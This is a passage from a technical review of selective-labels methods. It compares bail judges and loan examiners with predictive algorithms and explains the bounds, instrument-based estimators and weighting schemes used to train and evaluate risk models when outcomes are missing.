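Rambachan then compared the judges with an algorithm that releases everyone below a chosen level of risk. Each policy's score counts the harm from missed court dates and from jailing people who would have appeared. Because the outcomes of jailed defendants are unknown, each policy has a range of possible scores, and Rambachan compared the lowest score in each range.

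For judges who failed the test, letting the algorithm decide every case improved the worst-case score under most ways of weighing the two harms. But it did not improve the score, or made it worse, when an unnecessary detention counted 0.3 to 0.8 times as much as a missed court date. For some weights, replacing these judges lowered the score by as much as 25%. Replacing judges who had passed could also lower it.

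Letting the algorithm decide only for the riskiest fifth and the safest fifth of defendants never lowered the worst-case score, and sometimes raised it by 20%. One explanation is that these judges had useful private information about the defendants in the middle, which would be lost if the algorithm made every decision.

The published article concludes that replacing judges where they make systematic mistakes dominates the status quo. In the working paper, "dominates" means that the worst case under this partial replacement is never worse than the worst case under the status quo. Each worst case is calculated separately, so the two calculations may assume different behaviour by the same jailed defendants. The result is a good reason to try partial replacement, but it does not prove that outcomes would improve.

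### Comparing overrides with the algorithm alone

Courts usually give judges a risk score and leave the decision to them. Angelova and colleagues study 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges received such scores between October 2016 and March 2020. The 2023 working paper gives the details, and the published article reports the same main results.

For each defendant, the judge saw a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm recommended detention for everyone with the highest new-arrest score, about 16% of defendants. Judges released 54% of these defendants and jailed 12% of the others, so they overrode the recommendation in 18% of all cases.

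An override may reflect a different view of how many people to release, rather than a different view of who is risky. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If judge $j$ releases 80% of defendants, they find the risk score $s(j)$ below which 80% of defendants fall. The comparison is

$$\Delta_j = P(Y^*=1 \mid D(j)=1) - P(Y^*=1 \mid \text{score} \le s(j)),$$

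where $Y^*=1$ means that a released defendant would miss court or be arrested again. A judge who follows the algorithm's ranking but chooses a different cut-off has a $\Delta_j$ of zero. A positive value means that the judge's own ranking led to more misconduct than the algorithm's would have.

Court records contain the judge's misconduct rate but not the algorithm's, because the algorithm would release some people whom the judge jailed. Since cases are randomly assigned, the researchers can estimate the missing rate using other judges, who saw similar defendants. Among defendants with scores below a given cut-off, they fit a line relating judges' misconduct rates to their release rates and extend it to the point where everyone is released, as Arnold and colleagues did for all New York defendants. They repeat this for a series of cut-offs so that they can compare each judge with an algorithm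 that releases the same share of defendants.

### How many judges improve on the algorithm

At the same release rates, misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm, with a standard error of 0.5. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better.

The city's totals show roughly what it would take to erase the algorithm's average advantage. Judges released 88% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and that group had a misconduct rate of about 14%. The rate among everyone judges released was 15.9%. For the algorithm's rate to be that high, the 12% whom judges jailed against its advice would need a misconduct rate of about 30%, twice that of the people released. The lenient judges' records suggest a much lower figure, since the line extended from them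 gives a rate of only 13.8% for everyone the algorithm would release.

This conclusion depends on comparing judges. If the researchers ignored how defendants were assigned to judges and allowed for jailed defendants being all safe or all dangerous, between 0% and 98% of judges could have done worse than the algorithm. When they extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and used bounds for the remaining defendants, the share was at least 87%. It fell to 76% when only missed court dates counted as misconduct.

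The researchers also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random, but this estimate is much less reliable. Under random release, the expected misconduct rate would equal the average risk of all defendants, which is 14.7% on the extended line. Since 15.9% of released defendants committed misconduct, that average implies a risk of only about 9% among jailed defendants. Yet two fifths of the jailed defendants had the highest new-arrest score, and 29% of released defendants with that score committed misconduct. Either judges jailed unusually safe people from the high-score group, or the line underestimates misconduct at full release. The estimated share of judges who did worse than random ranges from 20% to 92%, depending on the curve, adjustments and outcome used.

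### Why the data cannot identify the best judges

The 62 judges heard about 610 cases each on average, and some heard little more than 100. For a judge with 610 cases who releases 83% of defendants, a misconduct rate of 16% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. With 100 cases, the standard error is 4 points. If a judge with 100 cases were truly 2.4 points worse than the algorithm, the judge would still appear better more than a quarter of the time.

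A count of the judges who appear to beat the algorithm would therefore reflect luck as well as skill. Angelova and colleagues instead assume that the judges' true differences from the algorithm follow a bell curve, estimate how much of the observed variation is noise, and calculate each judge's probability of doing worse than the algorithm. The 90% is the average of these probabilities. They warn that estimates for single judges are generally too imprecise to be reliable.

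The evidence that most judges do worse than the algorithm is stronger than the evidence that some do better. The estimate that 10% do better has a standard error of about 6 points, so it does not rule out zero. A bell curve also assigns some probability to judges doing better, even if none do. Replacing the straight line with a more flexible curve lowers the estimate to about 2%.

Judges do differ in lasting ways, however. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. When a judge's earlier cases predicted a misconduct rate 1 point higher relative to the algorithm, the judge's rate in the later half was 0.69 points higher on average (standard error 0.27).

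### What distinguishes the better judges

Angelova and colleagues labelled judges as high-skill if their estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. This definition is generous, since a judge with an 85% chance of doing worse would qualify. The group heard about a fifth of the cases, and its misconduct rate was on average 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's. Some of that advantage is probably luck, because the researchers used the same outcomes to choose the group and to measure its performance.

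High-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and responded to the recorded features in similar ways. They seem to differ mainly in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The researchers trained models to predict each group's release decisions from the algorithm's inputs. High-skill judges did better than the model of their own decisions, which suggests that their departures from their usual pattern reflected useful information. Low-skill judges did worse than the model of theirs, and Kleinberg and colleagues found that New York judges as a whole did too.

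Some of this additional information appeared in the judges' case reports. Low-skill judges were 9 percentage points less likely to release someone with an out-of-state address, and high-skill judges were 3 points less likely, although the address did not strongly predict misconduct. Low-skill judges also reacted more to unrelated events. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. High-skill judges' release rates hardly changed, though the difference between the groups was only marginally significant.

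Judges' backgrounds explained little of the difference in their skill. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but this was the only demographic or career difference that stood out among the several traits the researchers tested. In a survey of 28 of the judges, high-skill judges reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when setting bail.

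High-skill judges also ordered drug or alcohol treatment and pretrial supervision more often, while low-skill judges more often required money bail. This could violate the exclusion assumption, because treatment or supervision may itself have lowered the high-skill judges' misconduct rates. Angelova and colleagues cite evidence that money bail does not reduce misconduct, but that does not show whether the other conditions do.

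### Making mistakes and adding information

Rambachan tests whether a judge makes mistakes, while Angelova and colleagues estimate whether a judge's discretion adds information to an algorithm. The two results can differ for the same judge. A judge who misjudges the riskiest and safest defendants might still beat the algorithm by noticing useful information about the other defendants. A judge who always follows the algorithm's ranking adds no information to it, but may still pass Rambachan's test.

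The studies also treat preferences differently. Rambachan lets a judge be more lenient towards some groups, such as younger defendants. Angelova and colleagues assume that judges care only about misconduct, the only goal the city's law allows, so they count leniency towards a risky young defendant as a loss of accuracy. They partly address this by comparing judges with the algorithm within groups defined by defendants' race, age, education and charge severity. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm, so favouring one of these groups is unlikely to explain the result. Judges could still have preferences about unrecorded matters such as family.

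Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on overrides suits every judge. A court could let skilled judges override the algorithm and restrict the others, but it would first have to identify the skilled ones. Estimating a judge's misconduct rate with a standard error of 1 percentage point would require about 1,600 cases, or about nine years at the average caseload in this city.

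## Loan examiners at a consumer lender

Many loan officers set the size and price of a loan, which often gives them more influence over the outcome than bail judges have through release conditions. In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021) studied a British lender whose examiners could only accept or reject applications. They tested whether examiners held some groups of applicants to a higher standard than others, and compared the examiners' choices with an algorithm's.

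The lender made small, expensive loans to people with poor credit. A first loan averaged about £290, lasted five and a half months and cost 663% a year in interest. Borrowers in good standing after a month could top up the loan to its original amount, and these top-ups were the main source of the lender's profit over the next year or two. Although 35% of first loans ended in default, the average borrower eventually paid back £267 more than the lender had paid out.

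### How applicants reached an examiner

At each of the lender's 24 branches, a receptionist took applicants' details and assigned each an examiner by blind rotation. Native-born applicants could get any examiner working that day, while foreign-born applicants got one with the same ethnic background. The examiner checked the applicant's credit history, interviewed them and decided on the spot. The study covers 45,507 first-time applicants and 254 examiners between May 2012 and December 2014. It leaves out online and phone applications because the rotation did not include them.

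Examiners approved about 76% of applicants, but 12% of those approved did not borrow. The label is observed only for applicants who borrow, so Dobbie and colleagues measured an examiner's leniency by the share of their applicants who borrowed, which was 66% overall. They compared applicants of the same nationality at the same branch in the same month. Measured this way, leniency differed by 36 percentage points between the most lenient examiner and the strictest. Part of that gap is probably due to chance, because a typical examiner saw only 179 of these applicants at a branch. A 10-point increase in measured leniency raised an applicant's chance of borrowing by 7.2 points.

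The rotation worked by day, but the comparison is by month. Even with a fair rotation, strict examiners' caseloads could differ from others' if they tended to work on days that attracted riskier applicants. To check for this, the researchers tested whether 13 recorded characteristics of applicants predicted their examiner's leniency. Together they did not ($p = 0.426$), although applicants with bank accounts did get slightly more lenient examiners, by about 0.4 points.

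### Profit on marginal applicants

The study uses the economist Gary Becker's idea that if a lender holds two groups to the same standard, the applicants it only just accepts from each group should be equally profitable. If the immigrants it only just accepts are more profitable than their native-born counterparts, the lender has been stricter with immigrants and could earn more by accepting more of them.

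Comparing two groups' average repayment rates can give the wrong answer about whether a lender held them to the same standard. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives an example in which white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. A bank that approves everyone with at least a 90% chance applies the same standard to both groups, but its Black borrowers repay more often. An analyst who looked only at repayment rates would conclude that the bank had been stricter with Black applicants.

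Differences between examiners make it possible to look at marginal applicants instead. Dobbie and colleagues in effect applied the ratio for marginal cases separately to each group, with profit as the outcome. For example, if a lenient examiner lends to 10 more of every 100 immigrants than a strict one does, and the lender earns £7,670 more from those 100 applicants, the marginal immigrants bring in an average profit of £767 each. Applicants without a loan yield £0, so no outcome is missing from the calculation. The method requires monotonicity within each group. Comparing the groups also requires the estimates to give each examiner similar weight in both.

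That last condition is harder to accept for immigrants, because they saw only some of the examiners. If Polish-speaking examiners were stricter with everyone, marginal Polish applicants would be more profitable even if no examiner treated Polish applicants differently. The researchers found that examiners' weights were highly correlated across groups, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

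The table shows the differences between marginal applicants, with standard errors in brackets. Default here means default on the first loan, which is close to the measure the lender used to assess its examiners.

| Marginal applicants compared | Difference in long-run profit | Difference in default rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrant minus native-born | £570 (£173) | −2.5 (11.4) |
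| Older minus younger | £348 (£163) | −14.4 (10.4) |
| Women minus men | −£10 (£128) | −8.3 (11.9) |

Marginal immigrants brought in £767 each in profit and marginal native-born applicants £197, a gap of £570. The gap between average borrowers in the two groups was only £102. The published profits of £340 for marginal younger applicants and £171 for marginal men appear to have been switched, because £171 for men and £161 for women cannot average to the £334 reported for all marginal applicants. This doesn't affect the differences in the table.

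The estimates for default are too imprecise to establish Dobbie and colleagues' conclusion that examiners were unbiased on this measure, which affected their pay. None of the differences is statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for immigrants runs from about 25 points below the native-born rate to 20 points above it. For older applicants, the estimate of −14.4 points suggests that examiners may have been stricter with them on default as well.

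### Why profit and default give different answers

Examiners earned a bonus that rose with the number of loans they made and fell with the number that defaulted in the first few months. They earned nothing for long-run profit. About 10% of them left each month, so the lender could hardly have waited two years to assess them.

Dobbie and colleagues explain the results with a model in which the short-run benefit of a loan to the examiner is a fraction $\beta_g$ of its long-run profit, and this fraction can differ between groups. An examiner with bonus rate $b$ and personal cost of approval $t$ lends when $b\beta_g \times (\text{expected profit}) \ge t$. The least profitable loan the examiner will make to group $g$ is therefore worth

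$$\frac{t}{b\,\beta_g}.$$

If $\beta_g$ is lower for immigrants, examiners will demand more long-run profit from them even if the examiners are not prejudiced. It could be lower because immigrants have less cash to cover a bad month and miss more early payments.

The data support the direction of the effect this explanation requires better than its size. Among applicants with the same predicted risk of default, predicted profits were £38 higher for immigrants than for native-born applicants, £24 higher for older applicants than for younger ones, and similar for men and women. But to explain a nearly fourfold difference at the margin, $\beta_g$ would have to be almost four times as large for native-born applicants. The model also implies that marginal immigrants should be the least profitable immigrants to receive loans, but at £767 each, they were much more profitable than the average borrower.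 Examiners therefore seem to have ranked applicants badly for long-run profit within groups as well as between them.

Prejudice is a less plausible explanation, since immigrants usually met examiners from their own background and the examiners tended to be older themselves. But the test can also fail when neither prejudice nor pay is involved. *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2020) shows that unbiased decision-makers can have different marginal outcomes for two groups if they care about something unrecorded as well as the measured outcome. Suppose an examiner requires £300 of expected profit from most applicants but only £200 from anyone with a sick child, whatever their nationality. If more of the marginal applicants in one group have sick children, that group's marginal profit will be lower even though the examiner applies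 the same rule to everyone.

The narrower conclusion that examiners did not rank applicants accurately by long-run profit is easier to defend, and the £570 gap is good evidence for it. *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* argues that marginal outcome tests can reject the claim that a decision-maker ranks people by an accurate prediction of a mandated outcome. The default estimates do not rule out that examiners ranked applicants accurately by early default, which is much closer to what the lender paid them to consider.

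An algorithm trained to predict early default could repeat the examiners' mistakes about profit. Long-run profit is a better training label for the lender but takes longer to observe. The data end in February 2015, so the study has at most three months of payments from people who applied in December 2014, and it misses most of the profit from their later top-ups. Profit is also the lender's goal rather than the borrower's, and Dobbie and colleagues could not tell whether applicants would benefit from more access to loans at these prices.

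### Lending by predicted profit or default

The researchers trained decision-tree models on people who received loans, one to predict long-run profit and another to predict default. They applied contraction to borrowers approved by the most lenient fifth of examiners, ranking the borrowers by predicted profit or predicted default. The bail study used a yes-or-no label, but the method also works for profit because a rejected applicant yields £0. The next most lenient fifth of examiners rejected a further 8.5% of applicants. The table compares the results of those rejections with the results each rule would have produced by rejecting the same number.

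| Who chooses the extra rejections | Change in default rate (percentage points) | Change in profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners | −2.3 | −£29 |
| Algorithm using all recorded features | −4.8 | +£38 |
| Algorithm without nationality, gender or age | −3.9 | +£33 |
| Lender's credit score | −0.5 | +£9 |

Dobbie and colleagues describe the examiners as nearly as good as the algorithm at reducing default. That seems generous, since the algorithm reduced default by about twice as much. The contrast is much clearer for profit. The stricter examiners turned away profitable customers and did worse than rejecting people at random, while the algorithm increased profit even without using nationality, gender or age.

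The study also estimates that letting the algorithm choose from all applicants would raise profit by £55 per applicant, or by £163 if it made only the marginal decisions. Like the re-ranking results for New York, these estimates assume selection on observables, so they are less reliable than the contraction results. They also assume the algorithm's predictions are perfectly accurate, even for people who never borrowed. Using the same predictions to choose applicants and to calculate the gain counts any overestimate as profit. The researchers checked their predictions on separate data, but only for borrowers, so the check cannot show whether examiners had good unrecorded reasons for rejecting the others.

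### When an examiner also sets the terms

All these comparisons assume exclusion, meaning that a loan turns out the same way whoever approves it. Suppose examiners A and B each see 100 similar applicants. A approves 80 and B approves 60, and A would approve everyone B approves. If both offer £300 loans, there are 12 defaults among the 60 applicants both would approve and 8 among the 20 only A would approve. A therefore has 20 defaults and B has 12, so the marginal default rate is $(20-12)/(80-60)$, or 40%.

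Now suppose A offers £600 loans, which are harder to repay. Of the 60 shared applicants, 18 default under A, as do 10 of the other 20. The formula gives

$$\frac{28-12}{80-60} = 80\%.$$

The marginal applicants default 40% of the time on £300 loans and 50% of the time on £600 loans. The formula gives a different rate for them because it includes the 6 extra defaults that the larger loans caused among the shared applicants.

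Methods that don't require monotonicity have the same problem. From the two examiners' records, an analyst would conclude that the default rate for all 100 applicants is between 28% and 48%, although it could be as low as 20% on £300 loans. The examiners' intervals overlap, so the analyst would have no warning of the problem. Contraction would unfairly compare an algorithm that chooses among people with £600 loans to an examiner whose borrowers owed £300.

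Chen and colleagues claim that exclusion holds automatically, but this depends on each applicant having the same label whichever examiner decides. In this example, an applicant has one label under A and another under B. We could define $Y^*$ as the label under the examiner the applicant was assigned. Chen and colleagues' formal condition, $Z \perp Y \mid D, Y^*$, where $Y$ is the label in the data, would then hold by definition, but $Y^*$ would no longer be independent of the examiner, because the same people default more often under A. Canay and colleagues state the single-label assumption explicitly, by requiring that judges do not directly affect what defendants would do.

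The British lender's procedures made the assumption unusually plausible. The lender set the interest rate, the length of the loan, the instalments and the maximum amount. Examiners met each applicant only once, and the law barred them from giving advice. Dobbie and colleagues call the assumption fundamentally untestable, so they defend it mainly by citing these rules.

The researchers checked whether examiners might have encouraged some groups to accept loans. Approval had nearly the same effect on borrowing in every group, and the estimates of bias were similar when they studied approval instead of borrowing. Encouragement would violate exclusion in the main analysis if it affected repayment, but not if it only affected who borrowed, since borrowing is the decision being studied. Borrowers chose how much of the approved amount to take, so a persuasive examiner could have affected repayment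 by leading people to borrow more than they otherwise would.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest looking for such problems by testing whether things that happen after assignment differ between decision-makers. Here, an analyst could compare how much each examiner's clients borrowed. Similar amounts would be reassuring, but a difference would be harder to interpret, because a lenient examiner's additional borrowers might simply have wanted larger or smaller loans.

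## Scoring and training credit models with several loan officers

The British lender's records were enough to estimate the profit on marginal applicants. A lender that wants a model to screen every application needs to estimate the chance of default among all applicants with a given record, including those no officer approved. Chen and colleagues show how to train such a model when several officers have handled similar applicants. The officers must only accept or reject applications, as the British examiners did, and not set loan terms, because differences in those terms would violate exclusion.

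### The same ratio under a different assumption

Let $Y^*=1$ mean that an applicant would default, and let $Z$ be a number that identifies the officer. Chen and colleagues' exact formula is

$$P(Y^*=1 \mid X) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(DY, Z \mid X)}{\mathrm{Cov}(D, Z \mid X)}.$$

With two officers, this is the ratio from the bail example, the difference in defaults divided by the difference in approvals. Under monotonicity, the ratio is the default rate of the marginal applicants. Chen and colleagues replace monotonicity with another condition, under which the ratio is the default rate of all applicants with the record.

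To see what the condition requires, let $c(U)$ be the covariance between $D$ and $Z$ among applicants with unobservables $U$, which measures how much their approval depends on the officer. Let $p(U)$ be their chance of default. Random assignment and exclusion imply that

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(DY, Z \mid X)}{\mathrm{Cov}(D, Z \mid X)} = P(Y^*=1 \mid X) + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(c(U),\,p(U) \mid X)}{\mathrm{Cov}(D, Z \mid X)}.$$

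The formula is exact only if the last term is zero, meaning that the hidden facts that make officers differ do not also predict default.

Suppose 100 applicants have identical records, and the officer phones each one's employer but doesn't record the call. Fifty get a good reference, and 20% of them would default. The other 50 get a bad reference, and 60% of them would default, so the default rate for all 100 is 40%. The table shows a lenient officer A and two versions of a stricter officer B.

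| | Approved with good reference | Approved with bad reference | Total approved | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 45 | 25 | 70 | 24 |
| Officer B, first version | 30 | 10 | 40 | 12 |
| Officer B, second version | 40 | 0 | 40 | 8 |

In the first version, A approves 15 more people than B from each group. The formula gives $(24-12)/(70-40) = 40\%$, which is correct. In the second, B rejects everyone with a bad reference, so A's extra approvals are 5 people with good references and 25 with bad ones. The formula gives $16/30$, or 53%. This is the right rate for the 30 marginal applicants if A would approve everyone B approves, but it is 13 points too high for the whole group.

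Neither assumption implies the other. In the first version, B could approve some people whom A would reject. That would violate monotonicity, but the formula would still give 40% as long as the disagreements within each group were unrelated to default. The second version satisfies monotonicity but not Chen and colleagues' condition. A lender would also hope to see the second version, because in it the strict officer makes good use of the phone call.

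Chen and colleagues describe three situations in which their condition holds. In one, the records contain everything needed to predict default. In another, the hidden facts that affect approval are independent of those that affect default. But selection on observables also holds in both of these, so the lender could use the approved loans without comparing officers.

The formula is useful only in the third situation, where a hidden fact changes the chance of approval by the same number of percentage points for every officer. In the first version of the example, both officers approve people with good references 40 points more often. Very lenient officers are unlikely to fit this pattern. An officer who approved all 100 applicants would approve both groups at the same rate. If this officer replaced A in the first version, the formula would give $(40-12)/(100-40)$, or 47%.

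### Training on a range of default rates

Chen and colleagues' other method needs only random assignment and exclusion. It calculates the range from the bail section separately for each feature profile, with lower and upper limits

$$l(x) = \max_z P(D=1, Y=1 \mid x, z), \qquad u(x) = 1 - \max_z P(D=1, Y=0 \mid x, z).$$

In the second version of the example, 24 of A's approved applicants default and 46 repay, while 8 of B's default and 32 repay. The default rate for the profile is therefore between 24% and 54%.

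A lender can narrow this range if it knows that every applicant's chance of default lies between some floor and ceiling, whatever the hidden facts are. Chen and colleagues allow for such limits but set them to 0 and 1 in their experiments, which adds no information.

They then turn the range into a weighted classification problem, which standard software can solve. Each profile gets a weight $w(x)$, whose sign is the training label and whose size is the cost of getting that label wrong. With the exact formula, the weight is the estimated default rate minus one half. With the range, it is

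$$w(x) = \max\{2u(x)-1,\,0\} + \min\{2l(x)-1,\,0\}.$$

The two terms measure how much worse each prediction could do than the other. If the model predicts repayment for the example profile and 54 of the 100 applicants default, it makes 54 errors, 8 more than if it had predicted default. If it predicts default and only 24 default, it makes 76 errors, 52 more than if it had predicted repayment. The weight is $0.08 - 0.52 = -0.44$, so the training label is "repay" and an error counts for 0.44.

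That label is right, because the true rate is 40%. The exact formula's estimate of 53% gives the label "default" with a weight of 0.03. This label is wrong, but its weight is small enough that evidence from similar profiles could easily outweigh it.

These weights treat rejecting a good borrower and approving one who defaults as equally bad. Few lenders would agree, since a default on a large loan can cost far more than the interest on a good one. A lender for whom the two errors have different costs would need a cut-off other than one half, and the weights would change with it.

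### An experiment with ten simulated officers

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on loans whose outcomes they could hide and later reveal. They used 10,459 approved home loan applications, each labeled with whether the borrower repaid before becoming 90 days overdue. They assigned each application at random to one of ten simulated officers and hid the label if that officer rejected it.

In their first set-up, the chance of approval is

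$$\alpha\,\sigma(U) + (1-\alpha)\,\sigma\bigl((1+Z)\times \text{risk score}\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that converts any number into a probability. The officers differ only in how strongly they respond to the recorded risk score. $U$ is the part of the borrower's actual outcome that a regression on the recorded features failed to predict. Because $U$ enters every officer's decision in the same additive way, the exact formula is valid. The second set-up puts both parts inside a single $\sigma$, which breaks the condition.

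The researchers set $\alpha$, the strength of hidden selection, to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Among people with the same record, $U$ has only two possible values, one for those who repay and one for those who don't, so the simulated officers respond to the outcome itself. In the first set-up, this makes the two groups' chances of approval differ by about 12 percentage points when $\alpha$ is 0.5 and slightly over 20 when it is 0.9.

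The five methods trained a model on

- approved loans only,
- approved loans reweighted by recorded features,
- all loans with every label visible, as an ideal benchmark,
- weights from the exact formula, or
- weights from the bounds.

The researchers repeated the experiment 50 times. Each time they used several standard algorithms to train models on 70% of the loans, then measured accuracy on the rest with all the labels restored.

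Reweighting by recorded features did about as well as no correction. The methods that compared officers did better, and their advantage grew as hidden selection became stronger. The bounds-based method gained most and beat the exact formula even in the first set-up, where the formula was valid.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the exact formula did worse because it divides one estimate by another. This problem is severe in their simulation because the officers' differences are multiplied by $1-\alpha$, which makes the denominator at the highest strength of hidden selection only a fifth of its size at the lowest. For an applicant with a risk score of zero, all ten officers are equally likely to approve, so the denominator is zero. The bounds involve no division, and they only have to put the profile on the correct side of one half, which even a wide range can do.

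The experiment is an easier test than a lender would face, because the data include only loans that the real lender approved and omit everyone its officers turned away. The simulated officers were also lenient. In the first set-up, every applicant had at least about a 13% chance of approval from any officer, so there were no never-labelled profiles. The results are good evidence that the bounds help with hidden selection among creditworthy applicants, but they provide little evidence about the applicants whom lenders usually refuse.

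### Scoring a model the lender already has

Many lenders already have a credit score and want to know how accurate it is for all applicants. In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy convert a range of default rates for each profile into a range for the score's performance. For a predicted risk $s$, the expected squared error in a profile with default rate $p$ is

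$$s^2 + (1-2s)\,p.$$

The error rises with $p$ if $s$ is below one half and falls if $s$ is above it. An analyst therefore finds the worst case by using the top of the range for $p$ when a profile's score is below one half and the bottom when it is above. If the example profile's score is 0.3, the error is between 0.186 and 0.306.

The true positive rate is harder to bound because the total number of defaulters is also unknown. Suppose half of a lender's applicants have the example profile, which the score flags, and the other half have a safer, unflagged profile with a default rate between 10% and 20%. The true positive rate is lowest if 24% of the flagged group and 20% of the other group default, which gives $24/(24+20)$, or 55%. It is highest if the rates are 54% and 10%, which gives $54/(54+10)$, or 84%. With many profiles, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy find these extremes by linear programming.

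Their method can use randomly assigned officers to set the ranges, but their analysis of lending data does not. It covers 372,346 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. About a third led to a loan, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. Default outcomes are missing for the other applications, some because the bank refused them and some because the applicants declined its offer, perhaps after finding a better one elsewhere.

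Instead of using an instrument, the researchers assume that people without a loan were between 1 and $\Gamma$ times as likely to default as borrowers with the same recorded features. With $\Gamma=1$, which amounts to selection on observables, the score's error is 0.143. With $\Gamma=2$, it could be between 0.138 and 0.182. The area under the ROC curve is 0.637 with $\Gamma=1$ and could be between 0.575 and 0.705 with $\Gamma=1.5$.

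The paper describes the first set of figures as mean squared errors, but they are probably root mean squared errors. A model that gave every borrower a 2% risk would have a mean squared error of about 0.02, and the square root of 0.02 is about 0.14.

With $\Gamma=1$, the error was 0.169 for applicants with below-median incomes and 0.136 for the rest. People without loans would have to be at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers before this difference could disappear. The score ranked applicants about equally well in the two income groups, with areas under the curve of 0.616 and 0.603. The errors can still differ because, when defaults are rare, squared error depends mostly on how many people default.

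The choice of $\Gamma$ would also affect who gets a loan. If the bank lent only to the safest third of applicants, training the model for the worst case under $\Gamma=2$ would change the decision for 10.1% of all applicants. The bank can't tell from its records whether 2 is high enough. In the New York bail data, random assignment alone limited the misconduct rate of jailed white defendants to at most 2.9 times that of released ones, although this did not compare defendants with the same records. If the bank assigned loan officers at random, it could estimate a limit instead of choosing one.

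### Prediction sets for individual applicants

A lender may want a range for one applicant's outcome, such as how much of a loan that person would repay. A prediction set is a range built to contain the outcome in a chosen share of cases, often 90%. Lee, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026), in *Distribution-free predictive inference with instrumental variables*, work out when such sets are possible without assumptions about the shape of the missing outcomes. The answer depends on what they call the identification index,

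$$E\Bigl[\max_z P(D=1 \mid Y^*, X, Z=z)\Bigr].$$

The index is the average across applicants of the highest chance that any officer would approve someone with that applicant's record and outcome. If the index is below the 90% coverage target, any method that guarantees that coverage must produce prediction sets that are infinitely wide on average. If it is above 90%, finite sets are possible.

For a yes-or-no label, the index equals one minus the average width of the bounds. In the example profile, the highest number of repayments under either officer is 46 and the highest number of defaults is 24, so the index is 70% and the range of default rates is 30 points wide. As with the bail bounds, disagreement among the decision-makers helps narrow the range.

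Lee and colleagues tested their method in simulations with ten values of the instrument and an index of 0.8, 0.9 or 1. The method usually met or exceeded the target coverage. When the index was below the target, the sets became so wide that they covered almost every outcome.

They also tested their method on real data with simulated gaps, aiming for 90% coverage. In British wage data, their instrument-based sets covered 90.3% of outcomes, compared with 86.8% for a method that assumes selection on observables. A survey of Americans' heights was closer to the loan officer setting because the instrument was the interviewer. There, both methods fell short of the target, with coverage of 87.0% and 84.7% respectively.

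### Methods that assume the records are complete

Several recent methods avoid these wide ranges by assuming selection on observables. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, evaluate a model that one institution developed and another wants to use. They mainly apply their method to hospitals, but a lender entering a new region has the same problem. Each labelled case gets two weights, one for how common its record is in the new population and one for its chance of having a label. The method needs no outcomes from the new population, but every kind of record must have some chance of a label in the original population.

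Ulichney and Coston note that they cannot test selection on observables directly from their data. Randomly assigned officers allow a partial test. If the assumption held, approved applicants with a given record would default at the same rate under every officer. In the second version of the example, the rates are 34% for A's borrowers and 20% for B's, so an analyst with enough cases could reject the assumption.

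A lender without such officers can still test its current yes-or-no rule. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* measures accuracy by the share of correct decisions and fairness by how close two groups' approval rates are. It tests whether any pattern of missing outcomes would make the current rule one of the best available compromises between accuracy and fairness. If none would, the paper constructs an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

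### Applicants whom every officer rejects

If every officer rejects a profile, its default rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. The bounds-based weight is then $1-1=0$, so the profile has no effect on training. The trained model still produces predictions for these applicants, but they are based entirely on data from other profiles.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, fill this gap with the experts' judgement. They first train a model to predict the human decision, which is recorded for every case. If the predicted chance of a decision that reveals the label is below a small threshold, such as 5%, they use the experts' prediction as the label. A lender would therefore label applicants as defaulters if their predicted chance of approval was below the threshold. In the weighted classification, each of these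 applicants' profiles would then get a weight of 1, the largest possible, even though nobody has seen any of these applicants repay or default.

The researchers tried this on calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A call worker decides whether to investigate, and the label is whether a child is placed outside the home within two years. The data included 47,305 children. The added labels made no difference to overall accuracy, probably because workers rejected few calls with near certainty. In a second test, the researchers altered the data so that workers rejected many calls and were always right to do so. The added labels then helped a great deal, but this test assumed that the workers were correct.

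*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) presents a later version of the approach and a theorem about when it improves predictions. The experts' shared decisions must be closer to the outcome of interest than the recorded labels are. A lender cannot check this for applicants who never get loans. The 2018 paper warns that experts may agree because they share a bias. If all of a lender's officers distrust people with foreign credit histories, imputing defaults would train the model to reproduce that bias.

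Asking experts for a prediction avoids treating every rejection as a certain default. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. It uses standard measures for patients whose outcome is clear. For the rest, it uses clinicians' guesses about what would have happened. Loan officers could similarly estimate each rejected applicant's chance of default, and the lender could use the lowest and highest estimates as limits in the bounds. If these estimates were 30% and 80% for a profile nobody approves, the weight would be $0.6-0.4=0.2$ instead of 0 or 1. The result would still depend on whether the officers' estimates are right.

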